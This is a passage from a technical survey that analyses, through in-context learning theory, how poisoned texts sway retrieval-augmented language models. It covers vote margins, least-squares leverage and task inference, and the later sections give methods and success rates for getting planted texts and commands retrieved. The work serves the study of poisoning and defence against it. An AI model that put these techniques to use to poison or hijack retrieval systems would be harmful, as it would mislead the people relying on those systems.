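A vote among several neighbours is harder for attention to compute. Wu and Cao (2026), in *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought*, proved that no one-layer transformer of this kind can compute a vote among k neighbours in a single pass when k is odd and at least 3. The result applies to prompts with at least k + 2 examples, all of them unit vectors in two or more dimensions with labels of +1 or −1. For any fixed parameters, the layer gives the wrong label on at least one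 such prompt. This holds even if the distances from the query must all differ by a margin, which can be as large as $2/(N+k+1)$, so the failure is not limited to near-ties.

The proof relies on the difference between distance and rank. In a single pass, the output has the same sign as a sum. Each example adds its label times a coefficient that depends on its own distance and place in the prompt. The sum also includes a term that doesn't depend on the labels. The softmax denominator is always positive, so it can't change the sign. Suppose k = 3 and there are five examples, A to E.

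- In one prompt, A is nearest, B and C come next, and D and E are further away. When B and C agree with each other and disagree with A, they should win, so their coefficients together must exceed A's.
- In another prompt, A, B and C stay where they are, but D and E move closer to the query than A. The three voters are now D, E and A. When D and E disagree, A should decide whatever the labels of B and C are, so A's coefficient must exceed theirs combined.

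None of A, B and C has moved, so their coefficients are the same in both prompts, and the two requirements contradict each other.

The same kind of layer can count neighbours if it may write down intermediate results and read them back, which researchers call chain of thought. In Wu and Cao's construction, each pass does three things:

1. Attention selects the nearest example that it hasn't yet selected.
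2. The layer adds that example's label to a running total.
3. It records a tag for the example, which lowers the example's score in later passes.

The penalty is 2 on the cosine similarity scale, which runs from −1 to 1, so an example that has already been counted scores below every example that hasn't. The penalty also keeps the layer from attending to the steps already written. After k − 1 written steps, one more pass gives the sum of the k nearest labels, and its sign is the majority vote.

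With the three texts in the table and k = 3, the first pass selects the planted post, which adds one vote for 90 days. The post's score then drops from 0.90 to −1.10. The second pass selects the help page, which adds one vote for 30 days. The third selects the list of common questions, so 30 days wins by two votes to one.

Training can also find this solution. Starting from zero and using only the correct result of the first selection as the target, gradient descent makes the attention increasingly sharp, and the penalty converges to 2. The trained parameters don't depend on k, so the same layer can take a larger vote by running for more steps. In experiments with 20 examples in 10 dimensions, accuracy approached 100% for k = 1, 3 and 5. Layers that Wu and Cao trained to give the three-way or five-way vote in a single pass did much worse.

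### What this would mean for poisoned text

Neither paper deals with poisoning, but its effects can be worked out from the vote margins. A single planted text can mislead a reader that has learned 1-NN, while one that counts five neighbours can withstand two at most. Layers with moderate sharpness fall between these cases. The one at β = 5 above resisted a single planted text because the honest pages together outweighed it. By this reasoning, the same model could be easier to mislead when it answers at once than when it works through its sources one at a time.

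If two planted texts are identical, attention in Wu and Cao's construction splits evenly between them, and the pair adds only one vote to the total. Each copy gets half the penalty, which is normally enough for the next pass to move on to a different text. But a slightly reworded copy would have a slightly different similarity, so it would add its own vote if attention were sharp enough.

Counting votes also can't help when the store is wrong about a whole class of questions. In *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026) analyse a learner that retrieves the nearest examples and takes a majority vote, leaving aside how a transformer would do this. They allow the labels in the store to be unreliable for up to a fraction ε of queries, and in that case no method that uses only the store can guarantee an excess error below ε/2. On those queries the store looks the same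 whether its labels are right or reversed, so any policy for answering them does badly in one of the two cases. Zhu and colleagues are concerned with sources that differ from the target, such as annotators with other opinions, but the same analysis applies to a store in which an attacker controls the nearest examples to some questions.

### From Bayesian inference to kernel regression

The networks discussed so far were trained on the task they performed, whereas a language model is trained on ordinary text. *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason why something like kernel regression might emerge anyway. It starts from an ideal predictor that is given the process that generated its training text and applies Bayes' rule to the prompt.

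In their model, a hidden Markov model generates all text. It moves at random between hidden states and emits a token from each, and every task has its own starting state. A prompt consists of n labelled examples of one task, separated by a marker such as a line break, and then the query.

1. The predictor works out which task it is facing. Each example is more likely under the true task than under any other, so the odds against the wrong tasks grow exponentially with n. This requires the tasks to be different enough to outweigh the improbable jumps that the markers introduce into the text.
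2. Once the task is known, the text of an example matters only through a matrix $T_x$, which describes how reading $x$ changes the probabilities of the hidden states. Write $v_x$ for the entries of this matrix listed as one vector. The probability of each label is a linear function of $v_x$.
3. Averaging the vectors of the examples, each weighted by its similarity to the query, gives back the query's own vector: $\mathbb{E}\big[(v_q^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v_x)\,v_x\big]=v_q$, where $\Sigma$ is the average of $v_xv_x^{\top}$.
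4. Because label probabilities are linear in $v_x$, the same weights can be applied to the labels. The result is kernel regression with the kernel $K(q,x)=v_q^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v_x$.

This kernel regression differs from the ideal prediction by an error that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, plus an error that remains however many examples there are. The second error arises because the kernel uses a $\Sigma$ computed over all the training text, which may differ from the right $\Sigma$ for the task.

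The theorem concerns an ideal predictor, and its link to transformers is weaker. Its kernel is an inner product, whereas softmax attention uses an exponential, and Han and colleagues call the correspondence a "loose analogy". They also list two known behaviours of language models that the theorem doesn't explain. Changing the order of the examples can change a model's answer, but a kernel average doesn't depend on order. Models also often do nearly as well when the labels in the prompt are random, which should make any average of those labels inaccurate.

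Step 1 is the weak point under poisoning because it assumes that all the examples come from the same task. Several planted examples that consistently follow a different rule would be evidence about which task this is. An ideal predictor that inferred a different task from them would also change its answers to distant queries, so the harm would no longer be limited to queries near the planted texts.

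### Examples that count for more than one vote

A weighted average isn't the best way to predict a very smooth function. Statisticians measure a function's smoothness with a number α. Values up to 1 limit how fast the function can change, and larger values limit how fast its slope or curvature can change. With n examples in d dimensions, the smallest average squared error that any method can guarantee is of order $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$. In three dimensions, ten times as many examples cut this error by a factor of 2.5 if α = 1 and 4.6 if α = 3.

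The 2025 paper by Shen and colleagues shows that transformers can nearly reach this rate for α up to 1 by imitating a Gaussian kernel average. *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (Ching, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) proves that transformers can reach it for every α by imitating a local polynomial estimator. This estimator uses weighted least squares to fit a line or curve to the examples around the query, then takes the curve's value at the query as its prediction.

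The transformer first computes each example's position relative to the query and its kernel weight, then the powers needed for the polynomial. Finally, it uses attention layers to run gradient descent on the least-squares problem. Its parameter count needs to grow only as $\log n$. In a simulation with 15 to 35 examples in three dimensions, a trained transformer was more accurate than a local cubic fit.

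The least-squares prediction is still a weighted sum of the labels, with weights that add up to 1, but some of them can be negative. Suppose the examples lie at 1, 2 and 3 on a line, the query is at 0, and the method fits a straight line with equal kernel weights. Extending the line back to 0 gives

$$\hat y=\tfrac43\,y_1+\tfrac13\,y_2-\tfrac23\,y_3.$$

As before, 0 stands for 30 days and 1 for 90 days. If all three labels are 0, changing only $y_1$ to 1 moves the prediction to 4/3, which changes the answer to 90 days. A plain average would move only to 1/3, and the answer would stay at 30 days. Changing only $y_3$ to 1 moves the prediction to −2/3, further from the label the attacker wrote.

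Ching and colleagues consider only honest data, but the formula undermines the vote-counting limits, which assume that a poisoned example can shift the margin by at most two votes. In a local polynomial fit, an example's influence depends on where the other examples lie, and it is largest when they are all on one side of the query. A planted example can also change the relative weights of the honest examples, which it can't do in a kernel average. So a poisoned item might not count as just one more vote, even if the model ignores planted commands and uses honest examples in the best possible way.

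### What the proofs assume

These results all concern networks much simpler than a deployed language model, or no network at all. Wu and Cao's impossibility proof applies to a single attention layer, so it does not show whether deployed models, which have dozens of layers, can count neighbours in a single pass. In the construction that does count neighbours, each written step is a vector with exact tags for the examples already selected. A deployed model writes its reasoning in words and need not go through its sources one by one.

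The training is also idealised. Li and colleagues fix part of the layer in advance and assume unlimited training data of exactly the right kind, as do Wu and Cao in their training theorem. The optimal-rate results assume that training finds the best possible parameters or comes close, and Ching and colleagues acknowledge that finding the very best is typically intractable.

Han and colleagues, Ching and colleagues and both papers by Shen's group assume that the examples are independent draws from one source, so their error bounds don't apply to a prompt in which an attacker has chosen some of the examples. The results that can cover such prompts are Li and colleagues' theorem on changed data and Wu and Cao's guarantee for examples at clearly separated distances. An attacker can weaken both by placing a text almost exactly as far from the query as an unpoisoned one.

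The largest difference is in what an example can contain. In the transformer constructions, an example is a position and a label in fixed slots, with no slot for a command. A retrieved passage runs to hundreds of tokens, and the model has to work out which answer, if any, it supports. When the labels are random, as in the simplest version of Li and colleagues' training task, parametric memory cannot help the network predict them.

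## How language models weigh examples and what rival accounts predict

A language model trained on ordinary text may not use the examples in its prompt the way these small transformers do. Researchers can check by giving a model and k-NN the same examples and measuring how often they return the same label, or by tracing how label information moves through the model's layers. But very different methods tend to give the same answer when every example is correct and unaltered, so the most informative experiments put wrong or doctored examples into the prompt.

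### Agreement with k-NN on real text

Narnoli and Surdeanu compared GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat with k-NN on six text classification datasets. For each test text, they retrieved the 1, 10, 20 or 30 training texts with the most similar embeddings. They gave the same texts and labels to each language model, to k-NN and to logistic regression, a simple classifier that can be trained by gradient descent.

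Two classifiers can be equally accurate and still disagree about individual texts. Narnoli and Surdeanu therefore measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the fraction of texts on which the two give the same label, and $p_e$ is the fraction on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose two classifiers each call 90% of texts offensive. They would agree on 82% of texts by chance, so an observed agreement of 82% gives a kappa of 0, and 91% gives 0.5.

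The table shows GPT-4o-mini's results with ten examples over all test texts. Relevance is the fraction of retrieved examples that the model itself judged relevant to the test text.

| Dataset | Accuracy of k-NN | Accuracy of GPT-4o-mini | Kappa | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (four news topics) | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| News Category (ten news topics) | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
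| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| Implicit Prompts (offensive or not) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| SemEval-2019 (sentiment of posts) | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| AuTexTification (human or machine text) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.51 |

On AG News, kappa between the model and k-NN was between 0.82 and 0.87 with one, ten and twenty examples. It would have been about 0.72 if their errors were independent and the labels equally common. They therefore share many errors, perhaps because both follow the examples, although ambiguous texts could also cause shared errors. On SST-2, kappa was 0.44, close to the 0.37 expected under the same assumptions, so most of the agreement there comes from both being right. On AuTexTification, kappa fell from 0.16 with one example to −0.02 with twenty, even though the accuracies were similar.

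Agreement rose with relevance across the six datasets, with a correlation of 0.67 to 0.69. The correlation reached 0.80 with twenty examples when a person judged relevance on a sample of 50 texts per dataset. But with only six datasets, a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and SST-2 and Implicit Prompts combine high relevance with only moderate agreement. Narnoli and Surdeanu warn that the link may not be causal. They suggest repeating the comparison with the same model and dataset while changing only the quality of the examples.

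Narnoli and Surdeanu conclude that the models behaved slightly more like k-NN than like logistic regression, but the lead is small. Averaged over the six samples of 50 texts, GPT-4o-mini's kappa with ten examples was 0.49 for k-NN and 0.48 for logistic regression. Llama's kappa with twenty examples was higher for logistic regression (0.61) than for k-NN (0.56). The comparison also favoured k-NN, because the logistic regression learned from word frequencies in at most 30 texts, while k-NN used neighbours chosen by a neural network. They acknowledge that a non-linear classifier might match the models better.

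The models also differed from one another. On AuTexTification with a single example, Llama returned that example's label for all 50 sampled texts, while GPT-4o-mini's kappa with k-NN was 0.06. A single mislabelled example would presumably have decided Llama's answers and hardly affected GPT-4o-mini's. Narnoli and Surdeanu didn't test this, because they used only the datasets' own labels. All three models are also small and date from 2024 or earlier.

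### How a label reaches the answer

Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, looked inside Llama 3 and Falcon models with up to 70 billion parameters. They describe a circuit of three steps:

1. The model encodes each text at the token just before its label, such as the colon in "Sentiment:". It does the same for the query.
2. Attention copies this encoding onto the label token, which then represents both the text and its label.
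3. At the query's own colon, attention looks for label tokens whose texts resemble the query and copies their labels.

The third step resembles the kernel average that a single attention layer computes. But it uses its own measure of similarity, because only some attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) pick out the right labels, and partly different heads do so for different tasks. More than half of the heads that copy labels do so almost at random, which pulls the answer towards the most common label in the prompt. In effect, they add an unweighted vote over all the examples to the similarity-weighted one.

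To test the circuit, Cho and colleagues cut the attention links that each step needs in all layers of Llama 3 8B. With four examples and no cuts, accuracy was 68.6%.

| Links cut | Change in accuracy (points) | Change after cutting as many random links |
|---|---|---|
| From each example's text to its colon | −30.6 | −1.6 |
| From the query's text to its colon | −28.4 | −0.6 |
| From each example's colon to its label | −3.4 | −0.2 |
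| From the examples' labels to the query's colon | −10.2 | −0.1 |

Removing the examples lowered performance by 17.9 points. Cutting the links from the labels to the query lowered it by 10.2, so more than two-fifths of the examples' benefit did not depend on those links. Cho and colleagues suggest several ways the model could bypass them, including two that involve the query encoding and the colons in the examples. The model can answer directly from its encoding of the query, which the examples improve. The colon in each example can also take in results from earlier examples and pass them on.

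The 3.4 points in the third row are hard to explain with a nearest-neighbour account, because the step in that row is what lets the model match a label to the query by how similar the label's text is to it. Either information from the texts reached their labels by another route, or much of the copying did not depend on similarity.

The circuit also gives more weight to examples near the end of the prompt. The model encodes two texts more similarly when they are close together in the prompt, so the last examples appear more similar to the query than they are. Cho and colleagues reject plain kernel regression as an explanation partly because it lacks this bias. A kernel that depended on position as well as similarity would fit better. Under that account, a planted example in the last place would count for more than one vote, and the order in which software lists the retrieved texts would affect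 the model's answer.

When a label contradicts its text, the two also partly cancel in the circuit's label token, so the model has a weaker signal to copy. A blatantly mislabelled example might therefore count for less than one vote, which would make the attack harder. Cho and colleagues expect this effect to be weaker in larger models, where the representations of text and label overlap less.

### Adding the model's own knowledge to the vote

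A model that already has an opinion about the answer won't simply follow the majority of its examples. Biau and Boyer (2026), in *A note on k-NN gating in RAG*, describe this with a mixture. The probability of answer $y$ is

$$p(y)=(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(y)+\lambda\,\frac{v(y)}{k},$$

where $p_{\text{LM}}(y)$ is the probability from the model's parametric memory, $v(y)$ is the number of the k nearest items that support $y$, and the gate $\lambda$ sets how far the system relies on retrieval. They offer this as a simple stand-in for RAG that can be analysed, not as a description of how a transformer works.

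Multiplying by $k/\lambda$ turns the mixture into a count of votes. Each answer scores

$$v(y)+w_0\,p_{\text{LM}}(y),\qquad w_0=\frac{k(1-\lambda)}{\lambda},$$

so parametric memory acts like $w_0$ extra votes, divided among the answers according to the model's own probabilities. This reading isn't in Biau and Boyer's paper, but it follows directly from their formula. Suppose there are two possible answers, the model gives the right one probability $p$, and all k retrieved texts support it until an attacker replaces $m$ of them. The wrong answer then wins when

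$$m>\frac{k+w_0(2p-1)}{2}.$$

For k = 5, this gives the following numbers of poisoned texts.

| Gate λ | Prior votes $w_0$ | Needed if the model is 90% sure of the right answer | Needed if it is 90% sure of the wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 1.7 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 7.5 | Not possible | 0 |

A prior that favours the correct answer can protect it even when the attacker fills the whole context window. A mistaken prior makes the attack easier, and an evenly split one has no effect. Questions about recent events or a company's internal rules could be among the easiest to poison, because the model may know little about them.

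Biau and Boyer's main results use a gate that is either fully open or fully shut. It opens when the expected loss from following the neighbours, plus a penalty for distance, is below the expected loss from following the model. The penalty shrinks as a trust weight grows, and this weight is the average of $\exp(-\text{distance}^2)$ over the neighbours. Because the weight depends only on distance, texts planted right beside the query would get the most trust. Biau and Boyer also treat disagreement between the model and close neighbours as a sign of possible hallucination. If those neighbours are planted, the same disagreement means that the model is resisting the attack.

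Early experiments suggested that models' answers depended almost entirely on the prior. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested six language models, each with two ways of scoring answers, on 26 datasets with 16 examples in the prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points. Performance depended more on whether the examples showed the possible labels, resembled the test texts and had the usual format.

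Plain k-NN would drop to guessing if its labels were random, but a vote with a strong prior would not, because random labels mostly cancel out. With 16 random votes for two labels, one side typically leads by three or four votes, and a prior worth clearly more than that would usually still determine the result. An attacker would therefore do better with labels that are all wrong in the same direction than with random ones.

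Larger models were more likely to follow reversed labels in their examples. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) gave models 16 examples per class and reversed a growing share of the labels. Small models' accuracy against the original labels barely changed. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with no labels reversed to 22.5% with all of them reversed, far below chance. Models trained to follow instructions were less likely to follow the reversed labels. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but its instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below chance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training on arbitrary labels undid this effect of instruction tuning.

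The more recent evidence also varies with model and task. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models matched reversed labels on film reviews only about half the time, no better than chance. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), in-context learning alone did badly on reversed labels in a task about whether a route leads back to its start. But all the models in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), including state-space models, which process text without attention, learned reversed labels on some tasks. So a single measurement of $w_0$ can't predict every attack, and a model can follow examples without an attention kernel.

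### Least squares and task inference

Many researchers have proposed instead that transformers learn from examples by fitting a line, either through least squares or through steps of gradient descent. Write the honest examples as the rows of a matrix $X$, and let $\hat w$ be the least-squares fit to them. If an attacker adds an example at position $x_a$ with label $y_a$, the prediction at the query $q$ becomes

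$$\hat y_{\text{new}}=q^{\top}\hat w+\frac{q^{\top}Ax_a}{1+\ell_a}\,\big(y_a-x_a^{\top}\hat w\big),\qquad A=(X^{\top}X)^{-1},\quad \ell_a=x_a^{\top}Ax_a.$$

The change is proportional to the gap between the planted label and the label that the honest fit predicts, so an attacker can move the answer any distance by choosing an extreme enough label. The planted example's position affects the change through its leverage, $\ell_a/(1+\ell_a)$, which approaches 1 as the example moves away from the rest. The fitted line then passes almost exactly through the planted point.

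Suppose three honest examples all lie at 1 on a line and have label +1, the query is also at 1, and the fit has to pass through the origin. Adding a planted example at 1 with label −1 lowers the prediction from 1 to 0.5, which still gives the right answer. If the planted example is at 10 instead, the prediction falls to −0.07, which gives the wrong answer. One step of gradient descent from zero also gives a negative prediction, because it weights each label by $q\cdot x_i$. An attacker facing a line-fitter would therefore benefit from planting an example far from the query, but in a nearest-neighbour vote that example would have almost no influence.

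The other rival keeps only the first step of Han and colleagues' argument, in which Bayes' rule turns the examples into evidence about the task. If $T$ is the true task and $T'$ is the attacker's, the odds after reading the examples are

$$\log\frac{P(T'\mid\text{examples})}{P(T\mid\text{examples})}=\log\frac{P(T')}{P(T)}+\sum_i\log\frac{P(x_i,y_i\mid T')}{P(x_i,y_i\mid T)}.$$

The query doesn't appear in the sum, so an example counts equally whether its embedding is near the query's or far from it. Suppose the prior odds are 20 to 1 in favour of $T$, each honest example is three times as likely under $T$, and each planted one is three times as likely under $T'$. The attacker then needs seven planted examples to outweigh the prior and four honest examples. This is equivalent to an unweighted vote in which the prior is worth $\ln 20/\ln 3\approx2.7$ votes. It differs from a nearest-neighbour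 vote because every example in the prompt counts, and because an attacker who wins changes the answers to all queries of that type.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a version of this formula to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model up to 128 examples of answers in the style of an unwelcome persona, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one. The examples had little effect at first, then the model's answers changed quickly and finally levelled off. The formula fitted this curve only if each further example added less evidence than the one before. Its predictions for held-out data had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities. The held-out cases differed in how strongly the researchers had altered the model's internal activations, so the test covered the same five personas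 and no new tasks. All the examples also matched the persona, whereas a poisoned prompt usually mixes honest and hostile examples.

| Account | Where a poisoned example has most influence | How many the attacker needs | Which queries suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour vote with a prior | Close to the query | Enough to outweigh the honest neighbours and the prior | Those near the planted examples |
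| Least squares or gradient descent | At an extreme position or label | One, if it is extreme enough | Potentially any |
| Bayesian task inference | Wherever it clearly fits the attacker's task | Enough to outweigh all the honest examples and the prior | All queries of the same type |

### Hijacking a regression

Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, tested the line-fitting account with attacks. They trained transformers from scratch to predict the output of a random linear function of 20 variables from 40 examples. In each attack, they replaced some of the examples to try to make the transformer return a chosen number.

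A single example can provably force any output from a one-layer transformer without the softmax. The attacker can fix a typical position and choose the label, or fix any non-zero label and choose the position. The line-fitting account predicts this result, because earlier work showed that this network performs one step of gradient descent.

In eight-layer networks with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, changing the position of one example was usually enough to bring the output close to the attacker's number. An attacker who could change only labels generally had to alter several. When Anwar and colleagues used the attacks derived for the one-layer network, these larger networks gave wrong answers but not the chosen ones. Attacks also transferred poorly between the larger networks and least squares, especially attacks designed against a transformer. These results count against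 both simple forms of line-fitting.

A kernel average doesn't explain the results either. In such an average, moving one example without changing its label changes only that example's weight relative to the others. The prediction must therefore stay between that label and the weighted average of the other labels. Anwar and colleagues chose their targets without regard to this range, so many must have fallen outside it, yet the networks' outputs came close to the targets on average. This suggests that moving one example also changed how the networks used the others.

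Large networks that differed only in their random starting values often resisted attacks designed for one another. Networks of the same design may therefore learn different methods, and no single account would then fit them all. Longer prompts made networks more robust when the number of altered examples was fixed, but made little difference when the fraction was fixed. This is consistent with a limit based on the share of altered examples, although any method that averages over its examples would probably show the same pattern. Training on prompts with three altered examples also made networks more robust to prompts with seven, so the number an attacker needs depends partly on how the model was trained. These networks were all trained on numbers, whereas a language model's labels are words, which can't be made arbitrarily large.

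### One wrong example among many right ones

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, tested pretrained language models on two tasks. In one, the model infers from solved examples which arithmetic operation a symbol stands for. In the other, it learns invented words for familiar things. The models perform at chance without examples, so parametric memory contributes almost nothing. Jiao and colleagues then changed one example to follow a different rule and left the others correct.

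Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58 on the arithmetic task. The losses persisted even with seven correct examples against one wrong one. On the arithmetic task, the wrong example's rule accounted for 81% of the answers that changed from right to wrong in Qwen3-4B and 71% in Llama-3.2-3B. So the models were mostly following the wrong example rather than just making unrelated errors.

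If a model took a majority vote, one wrong example in eight should not change its answer. Bayesian inference should not favour the minority either, if each example carries similar evidence. A model that picked its answers in proportion to the votes would lose about 12 points to one wrong example in eight, which might explain some of the average loss but can't explain a loss of 58 points. A similarity-weighted vote could explain that if the wrong example were much closer to the query than the others, but then the damage should depend on the example's content. Jiao and colleagues found that the damage depended on the example's place in the prompt, even though every example was equally informative about the rule.

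They traced the failure to two groups of attention heads. Heads in the early and middle layers attend heavily to certain positions in the prompt and are very sensitive to wrong examples there. Other heads, in late layers, favour the right rule much less when a single example is wrong. Switching off five to ten heads of either kind improved accuracy on poisoned prompts by up to about 11% in relative terms, while switching off random heads reduced it. The position bias that Cho and colleagues measured on unpoisoned examples therefore also appears under attack, and a poisoned example in a position these heads attend to heavily can count for several votes.

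### Correct labels, altered text

Another assumption behind the vote count is that an attacker has to get wrong labels into the prompt. *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack, ICLPoison, that leaves every label correct. It changes at most five words or characters in an example's text, or adds up to five tokens, choosing the changes that most disturb the model's internal representations. Each prompt contained five examples drawn at random from the altered training set.

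| Model, on film reviews (SST-2) | Original examples | Random labels | Synonyms swapped | Characters swapped | Tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 88.6% | 82.1% | 18.5% | 26.8% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4 | 95.1% | 92.5% | 81.5% | 86.1% | 82.3% |

None of the three accounts, in its simple form, predicts how far Llama2's accuracy fell. If the altered texts only disrupted how the model judges similarity, it would copy correct labels from the wrong examples and do no worse than guessing, which gives 50% with two classes. When words were swapped for synonyms, accuracy was between 12% and 19% on all five datasets, whether they had two, three or four classes. This suggests that the model often stopped giving a valid label. ICLPoison is better understood as damaging the model's ability to read the examples than as making the examples favour a wrong answer.

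He and colleagues also altered only part of the training set. Llama2's accuracy on film reviews fell by more than 7 points when they altered 10% of the examples and by 15 when they altered 20%. If the damage required a majority of the five examples in the prompt to be altered, the expected losses would be about 0.6 and 4 points. If one altered example were enough to cause the full damage, they would be about 29 and 47. A loss proportional to the altered share would be 7 and 14 points, close to the measured losses. So on average each altered example added to the harm, with no sign of a threshold at one half.

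GPT-4 lost only about 10 points on average. Because He and colleagues could not see its internal representations, they designed the changes on Llama2-7B, which made the attack weaker. But other open models lost more than 30 points from the same changes, so the use of a stand-in probably doesn't fully explain GPT-4's smaller loss. Jiao and colleagues' models have at most eight billion parameters. The clearest departures from the vote thus come from small models, and whether one bad example would outweigh seven good ones in a frontier model of 2026 is still unknown.

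## How poisoned text gets retrieved

However a model weighs the texts in its prompt, a planted text can do nothing until a search puts it there. The nearest-neighbour argument assumes that the search picks the stored items closest to the query. For an agent that searches by embedding this is exactly true, because the retriever runs a nearest-neighbour search, as Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, point out. With cosine similarity as the measure of closeness, a single planted text $p$ reaches the top-k for a question $q$ when

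$$\cos(q,p)>s_k(q),$$

where $s_k(q)$ is the similarity of the k-th closest honest text. To fill all k places, an attacker needs k texts that are closer than the closest honest one.

Some retrievers use the dot product instead of the cosine, so the length of a text's vector counts as well as its direction. Doubling the vector's length doubles the score, so this is no longer a nearest-neighbour search. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) found such retrievers easier to attack than ones that use cosine similarity.

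### Aiming at one known question

An attacker who can write a text can choose its position, because the encoder computes the position from the words. Some words must bring the text close to the question, and the rest carry the false statement or the command. The simplest method is to open with the question itself, as Zou and colleagues did in their black-box setting. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* tested this on 623 science and medicine questions from two collections, with five planted texts per question and a small pretrained embedding model. When the texts contained only the question, at least one reached the top ten every time. With a test command appended, at least one did so for every question in one collection and for 98.8% of questions in the other.

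The attacker doesn't need the exact wording of the question. On 162 longer questions, with a search that combined keywords and embeddings, texts that shared only two randomly chosen words with the question reached the top ten 40% of the time. Texts that shared four words reached it 90% of the time.

Attackers who know the embedding model's parameters can do better than copying. Ben-Tov and Sharif began a passage with a fixed harmful statement, then searched for 100 more tokens that would bring the whole passage as close as possible to the question. For each of 50 questions, one such passage ranked first among 8.8 million on all nine retrievers tested. On the five that used cosine similarity, the average similarity between passage and question ranged from 0.83 to 0.97.

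These figures help explain why a large store gives so little protection. Adding documents on other subjects leaves the threshold $s_k(q)$ unchanged, and even adding documents on every subject raises it only slowly. Suppose the similarities between a question and the stored texts are normally distributed with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The fifth-closest text then has a similarity of about 0.43 in a store of 10,000 texts, 0.54 in a store of a million and 0.63 in a store of 100 million. Real similarities won't follow this distribution exactly, but a planted text with a similarity of 0.9 is far above all three values.

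### Eleven collections and one planted text

Much of the earlier research on planted commands assumed that the model would see them. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (USENIX Security 2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues tested whether a search would find them at all. They sampled 100 questions from each of 11 public collections and planted one text per question. Each text carried the same command, which was unrelated to the questions. On its own, the command never reached the top five results. A planted command must still be close to the question to be retrieved, whatever it might do once a model reads it.

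Copying the question in front of the command helped much less than in the previous experiment, succeeding only about 20% of the time on one collection. This is probably because a long, unrelated command pulls the embedding away from the question, and because only one text was planted and five texts were retrieved instead of ten. Chang and colleagues therefore searched for a better prefix. Their attacker can submit texts to the embedding model and read the vectors, but can't see the model's parameters or the store. The search starts from random prefixes, keeps the 20% that bring the text closest to the question, draws new prefixes that resemble those, and repeats. With OpenAI's embedding model, this cost about $0.21 per question.

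The table shows how often the planted text reached the top five on seven of the collections, with an open embedding model.

| Collection | Texts in the store | Prefix of five tokens | Prefix of ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO (web search) | 8.8 million | 35% | 74% |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 5.4 million | 62% | 99.8% |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 5.2 million | 80% | 100% |
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 49% | 99% |
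| TREC-COVID (medical papers) | 171,000 | 8% | 88% |
| FiQA (finance) | 58,000 | 73% | 98% |
| SCIDOCS (scientific papers) | 26,000 | 78% | 100% |

With ten tokens, the attack's average success rate across all 11 collections was 94%. Chang and colleagues saw no relation between collection size and attack success. The two lowest rates were for MS MARCO, the largest collection, and ArguAna (78%), which is far smaller.

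The similarity of the fifth-closest honest text better predicted whether the attack succeeded. On MS MARCO, it averaged 0.82 for questions where the attack failed and 0.75 where it succeeded. On NFCorpus, a medical collection where the attack never failed, it averaged about 0.64. This fits the density prediction, since more honest text close to the question means a higher threshold. The comparison between collections is weak evidence because they also differ in subject and question length. The comparison within MS MARCO mostly avoids this problem.

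The stress test on science and medicine questions allows a more direct check of whether the local share matters more than the share of the whole store. In one condition, the only planted texts in the store were the five aimed at the question under test. In another, the store held the planted texts for every question. On one collection, with the combined search, the poisoned share of the store was 0.1% in the first condition and 22% in the second, but the average number of poisoned texts in the top ten rose only from 5.0 to 6.3. The increase came from texts aimed at other, presumably similar, questions.

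In the same experiments, a single planted text reached the top ten for every question on that collection. Planting five texts instead of one lowered the share of questions that still had a relevant legitimate document in the top ten from 65% to 55%. Extra planted texts therefore add votes and push out legitimate ones, but one is enough for an attacker who only needs the agent to read it.

The main obstacle for this attacker is not knowing which embedding model the system uses. Chang and colleagues tested prefixes made for one model on others, using the finance collection. Prefixes made for OpenAI's model worked 74% of the time on average across the eight models, while those made for a small Qwen model worked only 10% of the time on OpenAI's.

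### Aiming at questions nobody has asked yet

An attacker who doesn't know the question has to find a position close to many questions at once. Suppose the likely questions have unit vectors $q_1,\dots,q_n$ with average $\bar q$. The average similarity of a planted text $p$, also a unit vector, is

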